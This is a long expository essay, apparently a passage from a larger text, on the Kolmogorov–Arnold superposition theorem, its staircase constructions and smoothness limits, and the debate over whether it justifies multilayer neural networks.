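Dzhenzher remarks that with four systems the bound is no better than the error of the zero function. With five, each round multiplies the error by about 2/3, so 12 rounds reduce it to about 0.8% of its original size. For $n$ variables, $2n+1$ systems give a factor of $n/(n+1)$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Ten variables need 21 systems and 49 rounds to bring the error under 1%.

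The last row of the table shows that using many systems can replace running many rounds. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides $f$ evenly among $N$ shifted systems and increases $N$ instead of repeating the procedure. This gives an approximation, whereas an exact formula with a fixed number of terms requires infinitely many rounds.

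This count explains why the construction uses $2n+1$ terms, but it took Sternfeld's 1985 theorem to rule out a cleverer construction with fewer.

### Repeating the rounds

After the first round we have five outer functions $\Phi_q^{(1)}$ and a remaining error

$$f_1=f-\sum_{q=1}^{5}\Phi_q^{(1)}(z_q),$$

which is itself a continuous function on the square. We apply the same procedure to $f_1$, with the same inner functions, and obtain corrections $\Phi_q^{(2)}$. Since the formula simply adds the outer terms, we can add each correction to the outer function that is already there. The next round does the same with the new error $f_2$, and so on. The final outer functions are

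$$\Phi_q=\Phi_q^{(1)}+\Phi_q^{(2)}+\Phi_q^{(3)}+\dots$$

If $\|f\|_\infty=1$, the corrections are at most about 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on in size, with each bound two thirds of the one before. These bounds add up to 1, so the series converges uniformly, meaning that the same error bound holds at every $z$. The limit is continuous because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. The remaining error tends to zero, so the limit represents $f$ exactly.

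Published proofs often give a slower rate. Actor and Knepley's version of Kolmogorov's argument uses boxes in which the current error varies by at most a sixth of its maximum. Each round then multiplies the error bound by $1/6+2/3=5/6$, so it takes 26 rounds to bring the bound below 1% of its initial value. For general $n$ their factor is $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Stability* (Dzhenzher and Freedman, 2025) keeps the variation within a box as an adjustable number $\alpha$, which gives a factor of $n/(n+1)+\alpha$ for a single function.

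Morris, following a proof by Torbjörn Hedberg, needs even less information about $f$ to reduce the error, only its sign in each box. For $\|f\|_\infty=1$, the outer function is 1/7 on boxes where $f$ is positive throughout and −1/7 on boxes where it is negative throughout. It can be anything between these values elsewhere. Wherever $f$ exceeds 1/7, at least three terms are 1/7 and the other two are at least −1/7, so the sum is at least 1/7 and the error is at most 6/7. Morris states the slightly weaker bound of 7/8.

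The error $f_1$ can change much faster than $f$ because it contains the steep parts of the staircases. The second round therefore needs smaller boxes, and later rounds need even smaller ones. A staircase with a fixed, finite number of steps cannot provide them, so Dzhenzher's 2026 construction, which uses such staircases, gives only an approximation.

### Steps within steps

Every round uses the same inner functions, so they must contain boxes of every size from the start. Kolmogorov did this by refining the staircases endlessly. At the second level we divide the whole interval again, including the old gaps, into much shorter steps and gaps, and at the third level we divide it more finely still.

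The new steps must keep the old boxes separated. In the example, the staircase could rise by 0.08 along each original step without making the intervals overlap. The second level uses only half of this allowance, leaving the rest for later levels. It again has finitely many boxes, whose values are some smallest distance apart, and this distance determines a new, smaller allowance for the rise along its own steps.

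The changes therefore shrink from level to level, quickly enough for the staircases to converge uniformly to a continuous function. Under this limit function, the boxes of every level still have disjoint images, and each round can use whichever level is fine enough. The limit is strictly increasing because later levels break up every step, so that between any two different inputs there are eventually two separate steps at different heights.

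Actor and Knepley give an example of how the construction fails without the allowances. They place each step at the height of its left end, so that a step starting at 0.3 has height 0.3. With weights 1 and $\sqrt2$, each level separates all its boxes. But as the steps become shorter, the staircases converge to the straight line $\varphi(x)=x$, and the inner sum becomes $x_1+\sqrt2\,x_2$. This sum equals ½ at both $(½,0)$ and $(0,\,1/(2\sqrt2))$, which is about $(0,\,0.354)$, although the two points lie in different boxes. The weights separate the finitely many boxes at each level, but the steps must also stay nearly flat to keep the boxes separate in the limit.

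Kůrková compares the inner functions to the Devil's staircase, a strange continuous function from the nineteenth century. The staircase equals ½ on the middle third of the unit interval, ¼ and ¾ on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. The flat parts have a total length of 1, yet the function climbs continuously from 0 to 1. Kolmogorov's construction instead replaces every flat step with smaller steps, and Kůrková calls the result a "second generation" Devil's staircase.

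She also calls its graph fractal, in contrast to the classical staircase, whose graph has finite length. This contrast is wrong as a claim about length, because the graph of any continuous function that increases from 0 to 1 on the unit interval has length at most 2, since no piece of it is longer than its width and height combined. The graph is fractal only in the looser sense that it has steps within steps at every scale. Song and colleagues report that in most known constructions the inner functions have zero slope almost everywhere, as the Devil's staircase does.

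### Existence without a construction

Several modern proofs replace the level-by-level construction with Kahane's argument. For a given $f$, Dzhenzher and Skopenkov consider all lists of five continuous inner functions for which some outer function brings the error below 6/7 of $\|f\|_\infty$. The error stays below this bound if the inner functions change by a small enough amount. Such lists also exist arbitrarily close to any five continuous functions, because we can replace each function with a nearby staircase that has very short steps.

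The Baire category theorem then implies that, for any countable collection of functions $f$, a single list works for all of them. Dzhenzher and Skopenkov take the polynomials with rational coefficients, which are countable and come arbitrarily close to every continuous function. Approximating an arbitrary $f$ by one of these polynomials adds a small error, which raises the factor from 6/7 to 7/8. The rounds then proceed as before.

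This short argument does not produce any particular inner functions, and Dzhenzher and Skopenkov say they know no explicit ones for their formula. Sprecher's version uses a single inner function, which is explicit. Song and colleagues describe how to compute it from the digits of $x$ using a recursive formula by Mario Köppen. For two variables, the base is 6 or higher.

### What depends on the target function

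We fix the systems, the step heights and the weights before choosing $f$, so the same inner functions work for every $f$. The choice of $f$ determines only the values of the outer functions on the images of the boxes and the level of boxes each round uses. For example, to keep the variation from the centre of a box below 0.01, boxes of side 0.01 are enough for $x_1x_2$, but $\sin(x_1+7x_2)$ changes faster and needs sides of about 0.0025. The same inner functions work for both because their construction already includes boxes of both sizes.

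All the information about $f$ is therefore in the outer functions. Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, wonders whether the early and late layers of trained networks have similarly separate roles. In her reply to Girosi and Poggio, Kůrková used the same construction but stopped it after finitely many steps, at which point ordinary sigmoidal units can approximate every staircase-like function in it.

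## The argument from the theorem to multilayer networks

Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich (1993) sum up the usual attitude to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem between 1957 and 1987 as "interesting math, but of no use". In June 1987 Hecht-Nielsen proposed a use for it in a short conference paper, *Kolmogorov's Mapping Neural Network Existence Theorem*.

### Hecht-Nielsen's network

Hecht-Nielsen started from a version of the theorem that Sprecher had published in 1965. As Funahashi states it, there is one increasing inner function $\varphi$ for each number of variables $n\ge2$, and every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube has the form

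$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=0}^{2n}\Phi\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\lambda^{p}\,\varphi(x_p+\varepsilon q)+q\Big).$$

Only the outer function $\Phi$ changes with $f$; the constants $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ stay the same, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like. Adding $q$ to each inner sum lets us use the same $\Phi$ in all $2n+1$ terms, as the offsets 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 did in the earlier two-variable example.

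Each piece of this formula corresponds to a part of a network:

| Piece of the formula | Part of the network | Weights | Bias | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_p$ | input | – | – | – |
| $\varphi(x_p+\varepsilon q)$ | unit in the first hidden layer | 1 | $\varepsilon q$ | $\varphi$ |
| $\Phi(\dots+q)$ | unit in the second hidden layer | $\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots,\lambda^n$ | $q$ | $\Phi$ |
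| outer sum | output unit | all 1 | 0 | none |

Hecht-Nielsen's theorem also covers functions with several outputs. The outputs can share the first hidden layer, because the inner function is the same for every $f$, but each output needs its own outer function. With ten inputs and three outputs, the first hidden layer has 210 units and the second has 3 × 21 = 63.

Hecht-Nielsen himself described the network with fewer, larger elements, in the single-middle-layer form discussed earlier. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that for functions with several outputs, the top layer has one element for each output.

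The paper claimed that for every continuous function there is such a network that computes it exactly. According to Ismailov, Hecht-Nielsen called this strictly an existence result, which does not tell us how to construct the network, and expected researchers to learn more about it in later years. Kůrková adds that Hecht-Nielsen hoped the theorem would bring new insights and tools to the field. Kolmogorov's formula was appealing in 1987 because no other result in the field offered such a guarantee. As Kůrková points out, the universal approximation theorems for sigmoidal units were not yet known.

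### Earlier observations of the link

Funahashi credits the connection between the theorem and multilayer networks to Uesaka in 1971 and to Poggio in 1983, in the book chapter "Visual algorithms". Beiu (*Larger Bases and Mixed Analog/Digital Neural Nets*, 1998) instead says that Hecht-Nielsen, Lippmann and LeCun, all in 1987, were probably the first. If Funahashi's references are right, Uesaka preceded all three by sixteen years.

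Poggio later became one of the theorem's two main critics. In *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (July 1989), Poggio and Girosi listed works that had used the theorem to justify multilayer networks. They named Hecht-Nielsen's paper and a 1988 review by Barron and Barron, and referred readers to a 1982 work by Poggio.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument for multilayer networks has four premises:

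1. Every continuous function on the unit cube has the Kolmogorov–Arnold representation.
2. This representation has the form of a network with two hidden layers.
3. The units of that network are of a kind that practical networks have.
4. An architecture that can represent every continuous function is thereby justified.

Hecht-Nielsen's claims, as later authors report them, cover only the first two. Premise 1 is a theorem, and neither side disputes it.

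Premise 2 is easy to check from the table above if a unit may have any continuous activation function. Whether it may is a matter of interpretation, and so is the number of layers. Reed and Marks, like Beiu, count one hidden layer in Hecht-Nielsen's network, and Reed and Marks discuss the theorem under a heading stating that one hidden layer is sufficient. On their count, the formula supports a shallower network than the one it was supposed to justify. However, their count depends on Hecht-Nielsen's larger output elements. With ordinary output units, the network has two hidden layers. Poggio and Girosi also count two, and they accept premise 2 in that form.

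Premise 3 is a claim about the networks people use, and as stated it is false. Funahashi objected that the units of Hecht-Nielsen's network do not have a given sigmoidal activation function, and Cybenko (1989) distinguished Kolmogorov's formula, which uses different nonlinear functions, from networks that use one fixed function throughout. The mismatch also affects training, which ordinarily adjusts only the weights and biases. In the table above, these are the same for all $f$, so only the function $\Phi$ is left to learn.

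Girosi and Poggio make two objections to this premise, that the inner functions are too rough and that the outer functions depend on the target function. In her reply, Kůrková tries to repair the premise by approximating these functions with sigmoidal units.

Premise 4 is not a mathematical statement. Whether it is true depends on what a justification is supposed to achieve.

### What "justify" can mean

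Justifying multilayer networks could mean showing that a suitable network exists, that one of practical size exists, that training can find it, or that it needs more than one hidden layer. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem proves that a network exists for exact representation when activation functions are unrestricted, and the universal approximation theorems prove that one exists for approximation with ordinary units. These proofs have some value because a single unit cannot compute "exclusive or", and one might suspect that larger networks have similar limits. Reed and Marks note that if networks lacked this ability, they would be too weak for many problems.

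To show that a network of practical size is enough for the functions we care about, we need an upper bound on both the number of units and the precision of the numbers they store. Barron's 1993 theorem bounds the number of units for functions whose high frequencies are weak. Kolmogorov's formula has only $2n+1$ terms, which seems an even better bound, but this count doesn't include precision. Beiu shows that even when the inputs and outputs can only be 0 or 1, the explicit construction needs about $2n\log n$ bits per weight, while the analogue hardware of the time managed only a few bits. Universal approximation theorems don't settle the question of size either, and Kůrková asked which properties of a function determine the number of hidden units and how fast that number grows with the required accuracy.

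Whether training can find the network is a separate problem from representation, as Poggio and Girosi note. Evidence could come from a theorem that a particular training method reaches a small error from a feasible number of examples, or from an experiment. We could generate 10,000 examples from a function with a known formula, train networks from many random starting points, and measure their errors on new inputs.

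A method for constructing the formula would not show that a network can learn $f$ from examples. *Guaranteed Intervals for Kolmogorov's Theorem*, by Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich, turns Kolmogorov's proof into a fast iterative algorithm that converges to a description of the network. Ismailov also cites a result by Brattka that every computable function has a network of this type with computable activation functions and weights. But these procedures start from a complete description of $f$, which gives its value at any point, whereas training uses only the examples available.

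To show that more than one hidden layer is necessary, we need a function that a network with two hidden layers can handle and a proof that one hidden layer cannot do so, or can do so only with far more units. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe such a result, which Eldan and Shamir proved in 2016. It gives functions that two hidden layers can represent with a number of units polynomial in $n$, but that one hidden layer cannot approximate unless the number of units is exponential in $n$. Reed and Marks report an older example by Sontag from control engineering, where a controller may have to invert a continuous function. The inverse can have jumps, and for some of these problems no number of units in a single hidden layer is enough, although two hidden layers solve them rather simply.

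Schmidt-Hieber (2021) writes that the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem "seems to offer an answer" to the question of why additional hidden layers help, but that this interpretation is highly disputed. On its own, the theorem shows only that two hidden layers are sufficient.

Funahashi's work shows that proving two hidden layers sufficient does not prove them necessary. In a May 1988 report, Funahashi used Sprecher's formula to prove that networks with two hidden layers of sigmoidal units can approximate every continuous function. The paper published in 1989 proved the same for one hidden layer, by a different method that began with an integral formula by Irie and Miyake. Funahashi kept the older proof, which was still correct for two hidden layers, but it no longer gave any reason to prefer two layers to one.

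A second hidden layer is necessary for continuous functions in one setting, where each unit may have its own continuous activation function and the formula must be exact. One hidden layer then gives a finite sum of ridge functions, which cannot equal $e^{x_1x_2}$, while two hidden layers can represent this function exactly. Each ridge function of two variables is constant along some direction, so differentiating the sum once along each of these directions makes every term vanish. (For terms without derivatives, we can take differences between nearby points instead.) The same operations turn $e^{x_1x_2}$ into a nonzero polynomial times $e^{x_1x_2}$, which is not zero everywhere. One hidden layer is enough if we accept an approximation, however small the permitted error.

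### A lookup table also represents everything

A lookup table shows the weakness of premise 4. Suppose a computer stores each input in 8 bits, so that each input can take 256 different values. A table with one entry for every combination of inputs can represent every function of those inputs exactly, whether or not it comes from a continuous function. If universal representation were enough to justify an architecture, it would justify this table as much as any neural network.

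For two inputs the table has 65,536 entries, which a computer can easily store. For ten it has $256^{10}$, or about $10^{24}$, which is too many to build in practice. Even the small table is useless for most learning problems. Poggio and Girosi compare collecting examples to filling in a lookup table, and define generalization as estimating the output where there are no examples. With two inputs, a thousand different examples fill 1.5% of the table and leave the other 64,536 entries unknown. The table can also represent everything without hidden layers, so that ability cannot be a reason for having them.

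Kolmogorov's construction is close to a lookup table, with places on the number line as addresses and values of $f$ as entries. Poggio and Girosi therefore compare the inner functions to hash functions, which convert an item into an address in a table.

Although the outer function is continuous, interpolating it can give wrong values for missing entries, because neighbouring places on the line can belong to distant boxes. In the earlier example with nine boxes, the box in the middle of the left edge has the value 0.707, which lies between 0.5 and 1, the values of two boxes in the bottom row. Suppose that $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$ and that we know $f$ only at the centres of those two boxes, where it equals 0.1. Linear interpolation along the line then predicts 0.1 for the box on the left edge, but the correct value at its centre is 0.5.

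More generally, an architecture that can represent every continuous function gives us no reason to prefer one prediction to another. For any finite set of examples and any new input, some continuous function fits the examples and equals 0 at the new input, while another fits them and equals 1 there. Both have a Kolmogorov–Arnold representation with the same inner functions. Ismailov's extension of the theorem to discontinuous functions only adds more functions that fit the examples.

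Reed and Marks remark that polynomials, Fourier series and wavelets are universal approximators too, so the choice among them has to depend on other qualities, such as efficiency and robustness. Poggio and Girosi wanted a method that also favours some functions over others. They proposed regularization, which means choosing a smooth function that fits the examples well. The networks they derived from it have only one hidden layer.

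## The first objection: the inner functions cannot be smooth

Girosi and Poggio (1989) answered Hecht-Nielsen in a five-page note, *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. They also made the argument in their MIT memo of July 1989, whose abstract uses the milder phrase "almost irrelevant".

In the memo, Poggio and Girosi argue that the theorem does not prove that a network with two hidden layers is a good and powerful representation. Their first objection is that the inner functions are not smooth. A network that learns must generalize and be stable against noise, which in their view requires smooth units.

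### Smooth targets and smooth units

The memo supports the link between smoothness and learning with Stone's 1982 result. For a function of $n$ variables with $p$ derivatives, the best error one can guarantee from $N$ examples is about $N^{-p/(2p+n)}$. Learning a twice differentiable function of two variables to an error of 0.05 therefore takes about 8,000 examples. A function of ten variables takes more than a billion if it has two derivatives, but about 8,000 if it has ten.

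These figures are about the smoothness of the target function, not of the units. The theorem's formula equals $f$ exactly, so if $f$ is smooth, the rough parts cancel and the network as a whole is smooth. For the same reason, a small error in an input changes the output only as much as it changes $f$.

The objection matters once the network is slightly wrong, as every trained network is. Suppose one outer function has a small, smooth error $e(z)$. The output is then off by $e(z_q)$, where $z_q$ is a sum of inner functions. This error can be as rough as the inner functions, and nothing cancels it. How serious this is depends on how rough the inner functions have to be.

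### Vitushkin's theorem

Superpositions of smooth functions are smooth. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, a formula for a function that is not smooth must therefore contain a non-smooth function somewhere. This leaves open whether smooth targets always have smooth formulas. Anatoli Vitushkin had shown in 1954, three years before Kolmogorov's theorem, that they do not:

*For every $r\ge1$ and $n\ge2$, some function of $n$ variables with $r$ continuous derivatives is not a superposition of functions of fewer than $n$ variables that also have $r$ continuous derivatives.*

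The proof measures a class of functions by its smoothness divided by its number of variables,

$$\chi=\frac{r+\alpha}{n}.$$

Here $r$ is the number of continuous derivatives and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the Hölder exponent of the last derivative. If the building blocks have at least one derivative and a larger $\chi$ than the target class, composing them cannot produce every function in that class. Functions with one continuous derivative have $\chi=1/2$ if they take two variables and $\chi=1$ if they take one, so composing the one-variable functions cannot produce all the two-variable ones.

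We can see why this ratio matters by counting the choices needed to describe a function in each class. If a function of one variable has slope at most 1, we can describe it to within about $\varepsilon$ by dividing the interval into $1/\varepsilon$ pieces and recording whether the function rises, falls or stays level on each. A function of two variables needs a grid of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cells, with about one choice per cell. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the function of one variable takes 1,000 choices and the function of two variables takes about 1,000,000.

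If none of the fifteen one-variable functions in the two-variable formula has a slope exceeding some bound $M$, small errors in them grow by at most a fixed factor, so a fixed multiple of $1/\varepsilon$ choices describes the whole formula. For small enough $\varepsilon$ this is less than $1/\varepsilon^2$, so there are too few formulas to represent all the functions. A larger $M$ only changes the multiple, and the Baire category theorem shows that even the formulas allowed by all the bounds $M=1,2,3,\dots$ together do not represent every function.

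Functions that are merely continuous have $r+\alpha=0$, so $\chi$ is 0 for any number of variables, and Vitushkin's theorem therefore does not contradict Kolmogorov's. Poggio and Girosi conclude that Hilbert's intuition was sound, but that the number of variables alone was the wrong measure of complexity.

*Smooth Kolmogorov Arnold networks enabling structural knowledge representation* (Samadi, Müller and Schuppert, 2024) applies the ratio to KANs. A finite network of one-variable functions with more than $k/n$ derivatives cannot represent every function that has $n$ variables and $k$ derivatives. For target functions with ten variables and 20 derivatives, the limit for the one-variable functions is two derivatives.

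They also count derivatives directly, and their method works on Kolmogorov's formula for two variables. By the chain rule, the formula's derivatives at a point, up to order 29, depend only on the values and derivatives of its fifteen functions up to that order, which are 15 × 30 = 450 numbers. But a function of two variables has 465 partial derivatives up to order 29, counting its value, and polynomials of degree at most 29 can give these any combination of values. Some such polynomial therefore cannot be written in Kolmogorov's form with functions that are 29 times differentiable, even if we choose all fifteen functions to suit it.

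### Smooth inner functions with rough outer functions

Vitushkin's 1954 theorem requires every function in the formula to be smooth. One might hope to keep the inner functions smooth and leave all the roughness to the outer ones. Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin ruled this out in the 1960s. Actor and Knepley quote their theorem in a general form, which for formulas like Kolmogorov's comes to this:

*Fix finitely many continuously differentiable functions $z_1,\dots,z_m$ on the cube. The functions $\Phi_1(z_1)+\dots+\Phi_m(z_m)$, with arbitrary continuous $\Phi_q$, form a nowhere dense set in the space of continuous functions, and some polynomial lies outside it.*

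"Nowhere dense" means that, arbitrarily close to any continuous function, there are others that these sums cannot approximate beyond a certain accuracy. In the earlier example with the inner sums $x+y$, $x$ and $y$, the function $x^2y$ failed the test with totals of ¼ and ½. Whatever outer functions are chosen, the errors at the six points must therefore add up to at least ¼ in size, so at least one of them is 1/24 or more.

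Roughly, the general theorem holds because a continuously differentiable function looks linear under enough magnification, and linear inner functions always have closed paths. The proof has to be harder than this, because an outer function that isn't smooth can be sensitive to tiny departures from linearity.

The theorem holds even when the number of terms $m$ is a million, but it assumes that the inner functions are the same for every target. Some targets, such as the product, have smooth formulas of their own. Song and colleagues can use twice continuously differentiable inner and outer functions because they only approximate $f$.

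### How rough the inner functions must be

Poggio and Girosi described the inner functions as "highly nonsmooth", and Kůrková agreed. But Vitushkin and Henkin's theorem shows only that the inner functions cannot all be continuously differentiable, which is a much weaker claim.

The inner function that Sprecher constructed in 1965 is Hölder continuous. Nakamura and colleagues give its exponent as $\ln 2/\ln(2n+2)$, where the function works for up to $n$ variables. The table shows how far an input error of one in a million can shift its value, assuming the constant in the Hölder bound is 1.

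| Inner function | Exponent | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sprecher's, 2 variables | 0.387 | 0.005 |
| Sprecher's, 10 variables | 0.224 | 0.045 |
| Sprecher's, 100 variables | 0.131 | 0.16 |
| Lipschitz, any number of variables | 1 | 0.000001 |

Poggio and Girosi also argued that rough functions take more binary digits to store, which would make the formula inaccurate at finite precision. This is a real concern for Sprecher's function. In the two-variable case, a table of its values accurate to 0.01 may need about 150,000 equally spaced entries, whereas a table for a Lipschitz function with constant 1 needs about 100.

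But the last row of the table is achievable. In 1967, 22 years before Girosi and Poggio's note, B. L. Fridman proved that the inner functions can be Lipschitz with constant 1.

A change of variable shows why this is possible. Take five increasing inner functions $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_5$ that work for two variables, and let

$$s(t)=t+\varphi_1(t)+\dots+\varphi_5(t).$$

When $t$ increases, $s$ increases by at least as much as any $\varphi_q$ does, so each $\varphi_q$ has slope at most 1 as a function of $s$. Every continuous function of $s(x_1)$ and $s(x_2)$ is also a continuous function of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the theorem still applies to it. Rescaling to the unit interval then gives Lipschitz inner functions that work for every $f$. Actor likewise reparameterizes a Hölder continuous inner function.

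This doesn't remove the roughness. To represent $f$ in the new variable, we have to apply the original theorem to $f(s(x_1),s(x_2))$, which can change very quickly where $s$ is steep. The outer functions then have to account for those rapid changes.

Actor and Knepley gave the first algorithm for computing a Lipschitz inner function in 2017. At each level, it splits every interval above a certain length by cutting a small gap near its middle. Before cutting, it fills any gap of a shifted copy that covers the same point, so no point lies in the gaps of two systems. The slope at level $j$ is at most $1-2^{-j}$, so in the limit it never exceeds 1. They ran the algorithm for eleven levels.

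They expected to extend the Lipschitz property to the outer functions, which they thought would answer doubts about practical use. The counting argument shows that this is impossible in general, even if $f$ itself is Lipschitz. If the outer functions were Lipschitz, describing the formula would take a multiple of $1/\varepsilon$ choices, but describing Lipschitz functions of $n$ variables takes about $1/\varepsilon^n$. An outer function with Hölder exponent $\beta$ takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/\beta}$ choices to describe, so for some Lipschitz targets the outer functions cannot all have an exponent above $1/n$. With ten variables and an exponent of 0.1, an error of one millionth in a hidden sum could change the value of an outer function by 0.25.

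So the first objection is correct if "smooth" means continuously differentiable, but wrong if the claim is that the inner functions must amplify small errors. A Lipschitz function has a slope at almost every point, though the slope need not vary continuously.

### Computing the inner functions

Rough functions can still be computable. Sprecher's 1965 definition of the inner function uses infinite sequences of intervals, so a computer cannot apply it directly. Nakamura and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that computes the inner function to within $2^{-k}$ for any chosen $k$, and they did the same for the outer function, given a program for $f$. Unlike a fast iterative method from 1989, their algorithms guarantee this accuracy, but they describe them as very complicated and "not yet ready for practical usage".

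In 1996 and 1997 Sprecher published a more explicit method that computes the inner function from the digits of $x$. The convergence proof assumed that this function is continuous and increasing, and it is neither. Köppen's *On the training of a kolmogorov network* (2002) proposed a corrected function but did not prove that it has these properties. Braun and Griebel's *On a constructive proof of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem* (2009) supplied the proof and gave a counterexample to Sprecher's version. For two variables in base 10, Sprecher's function equals 0.55175 at 0.58999 but only 0.55 at 0.59.

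Köppen's function is an example of a computable inner function. In the same setting, it equals 0.5 at 0.50, 0.501 at 0.51, and so on up to 0.508 at 0.58. At 0.60 it equals 0.6, and at 0.59 it equals 0.554, halfway between its values at 0.58 and 0.60. It rises by only 0.008 between 0.50 and 0.58, then by 0.092 between 0.58 and 0.60. Later digits repeat this pattern on smaller scales, with even flatter steps.

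Braun and Griebel believed they had given the first correct constructive proof. That is debatable, because Nakamura and colleagues had proved in 1993 that a version with Sprecher's older function is computable.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because it evaluates $f$ on a regular grid with at least $2n+2$ points per axis, even at the coarsest level. That is at least 36 points for two variables and about $2.7\times10^{13}$ for ten. Braun and Griebel call the method highly inefficient in higher dimensions and recommend approximating the outer functions. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) distinguishes methods that approximate the outer functions but keep the inner function fixed from exact constructions and from methods that approximate both the inner and outer functions. Methods of this last kind can use smooth functions throughout.

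### Noise inside the network

Noise can also arise inside the network, for example from rounding or imprecise hardware. *A Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural Model for Cascading Extremes* (2025) proves that small errors in the inner and outer functions cause only small errors in the output, provided that the outer functions are Lipschitz. If the inner functions are off by at most $\delta$, the outer functions by at most $\eta$, and the Lipschitz constant is $L$, the triangle inequality limits the output error to

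$$(2n+1)(nL\delta+\eta).$$

For two variables with $L=1$ and errors of 0.001 in every function, this is 0.015. The paper's assumptions are much stronger than those of Kolmogorov's theorem, because many target functions have no formula with Lipschitz outer functions. The paper describes its assumptions as nearly as mild as the theorem's.

The stability theorem of Dzhenzher and Freedman covers any countable collection of known distortions of the inner values, as long as we choose a new outer function for each distortion. For each distortion, the proof builds staircases that are flat after the distortion is applied, so the usual argument with boxes still works.

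The distortion must act before the values from different inputs are added, because a distortion applied afterwards could turn the five sums for two variables into $x_1$, $x_2$ and three zeros. The outer functions could then produce only functions of the form $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$, and $x_1x_2$ cannot be written that way.

Dzhenzher and Freedman could not extend the theorem to continuous families of distortions, not even to shifts of the hidden values. If each sum had its own outer function, shifts would be harmless, because shifting each outer function by the same amount would cancel them. But their theorem uses the same outer function for all the sums. As the shifts vary, the values of two boxes from different systems can move towards each other and cross. As they approach, the outer function has to change between two unrelated values of $f$ over a shorter and shorter distance, so its slope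 grows without limit.

The theorem does not resolve Poggio and Girosi's worry about noise. It may help with a disturbance that lasts long enough to measure. Dzhenzher, for example, mentions analogue drift in specialised hardware, where one could in principle recalibrate the outer function. But random noise is unknown and differs each time the network runs, so one cannot recalibrate the outer function to correct for it.

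A theorem that Dzhenzher published in August 2026 comes closer. It uses a single outer function that works for all shifts up to a known size $C$. The inner functions place the values of different boxes more than $2C$ apart, and the outer function is constant within $C$ of each value. A shifted value therefore still gives the right output for its box. Since the outer function doesn't depend on the shift, the shift can change from one input to the next, as noise does.

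However, Dzhenzher could not repeat the rounds, so the error never falls below the bound for a single round. For two variables, reducing that bound to about 1% of $\|f\|_\infty$ requires 202 systems.

The noise must also be very small compared with the range of the hidden values. With 100 boxes per axis, each system for two variables has 10,000 boxes, so its values span about $20{,}000\,C$. For ten variables they span about $2\times10^{20}\,C$, so the hidden sums must be accurate to about 20 digits, but double-precision arithmetic has only about 16. Any construction that gives each box its own place on the number line has this problem, however smooth its inner functions are.

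## The second objection: the outer functions depend on the target

In the 1989 memo, Poggio and Girosi's second objection is that Kolmogorov's network lacks fixed units, because the form of its outer function changes with the target function $f$. They argue that useful representations for learning have "fixed units and modifiable parameters". They add that the outer function is at least as complex as $f$, measured by the number of bits needed to describe it.

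### Fixed units and adjustable numbers

In the memo, learning starts from a function $F(W,x)$ that depends continuously on a fixed number of parameters $W$, and training adjusts $W$ to fit the examples as well as possible. For a network of sigmoidal units, $W$ is the list of weights and biases. In Hecht-Nielsen's network, everything specific to $f$ is in the function $\Phi$. Ismayilova and Ismailov call this activation function the only parameter that depends on $f$, but it is a continuous function, not a finite list of numbers like $W$.

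Kůrková restates the objection as the stronger claim that the outer functions depend on $f$ and "hence" have no parametrized form. That doesn't follow, since the weights of any trained network also depend on what it has learned. The question is whether finitely many numbers can describe each outer function.

The outer functions in an exact formula cannot all come from a family with a fixed number of continuously adjustable parameters, but no network with such parameters can represent every continuous function exactly. As long as the parameters $W$ stay within some bound, the functions $F(W,\cdot)$ that the network can produce share a limit on how quickly they can change, so arbitrarily close to any continuous function there is another that is not among them. Allowing ever larger bounds does not help, as with the bounds on slope in the argument for Vitushkin's theorem. This part of the objection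 therefore counts against exact representation in general.

The claim about bits is also correct. The inner functions are fixed, so knowing the outer function to within $\varepsilon$ gives us $f$ to within $(2n+1)\varepsilon$. With two variables, a description of the outer function to within 0.002 therefore describes $f$ to within 0.01, and it cannot be shorter than the shortest description of $f$ to that accuracy. But the same lower bound applies to the weights of any network that approximates $f$ to within 0.01, because they also describe $f$ to that accuracy.

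The objection would be more serious if the outer function needed far more bits than $f$. Poggio and Girosi wrote that little seemed to be known about the outer function's smoothness, and that it might or might not be smooth, even when $f$ is differentiable. Schmidt-Hieber makes a stronger claim, that the outer function can vary wildly even when $f$ is smooth. Dzhenzher and Freedman also encountered an open question about the regularity of the outer functions and consider it relevant to the debate.

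Roughness matters because it determines the number of parameters. Suppose we approximate the outer function by a weighted sum of fixed functions, $\Phi(z)\approx\sum_k c_k b_k(z)$, where each $b_k$ could be a small triangular bump. Kolmogorov's formula with a single outer function then becomes

$$f(x)\approx\sum_k c_k\Big(\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} b_k(z_q)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is a fixed function of the inputs, and only the weights $c_k$ depend on $f$. The memo itself lists schemes of this kind among the classical approximation methods. So once we settle for an approximation, the objection comes down to how many weights we need. Schmidt-Hieber modified the theorem so that this number can be worked out.

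### Interleaving the digits

The first modification drops the continuity requirement. We write the two inputs as decimals and interleave their digits, so that $(0.37, 0.82)$ becomes the single number 0.3872. We can recover both inputs from this code, so we define an outer function $g$ by $g(0.3872)=f(0.37,0.82)$ and do the same for every other code.

The code is a sum of one-variable functions, as in Kolmogorov's formula. The inner function $\psi$ spreads the digits of its input apart, so that $\psi(0.37)=3.07$ and $\psi(0.82)=8.02$, and

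$$\frac{\psi(0.37)}{10}+\frac{\psi(0.82)}{100}=0.307+0.0802=0.3872.$$

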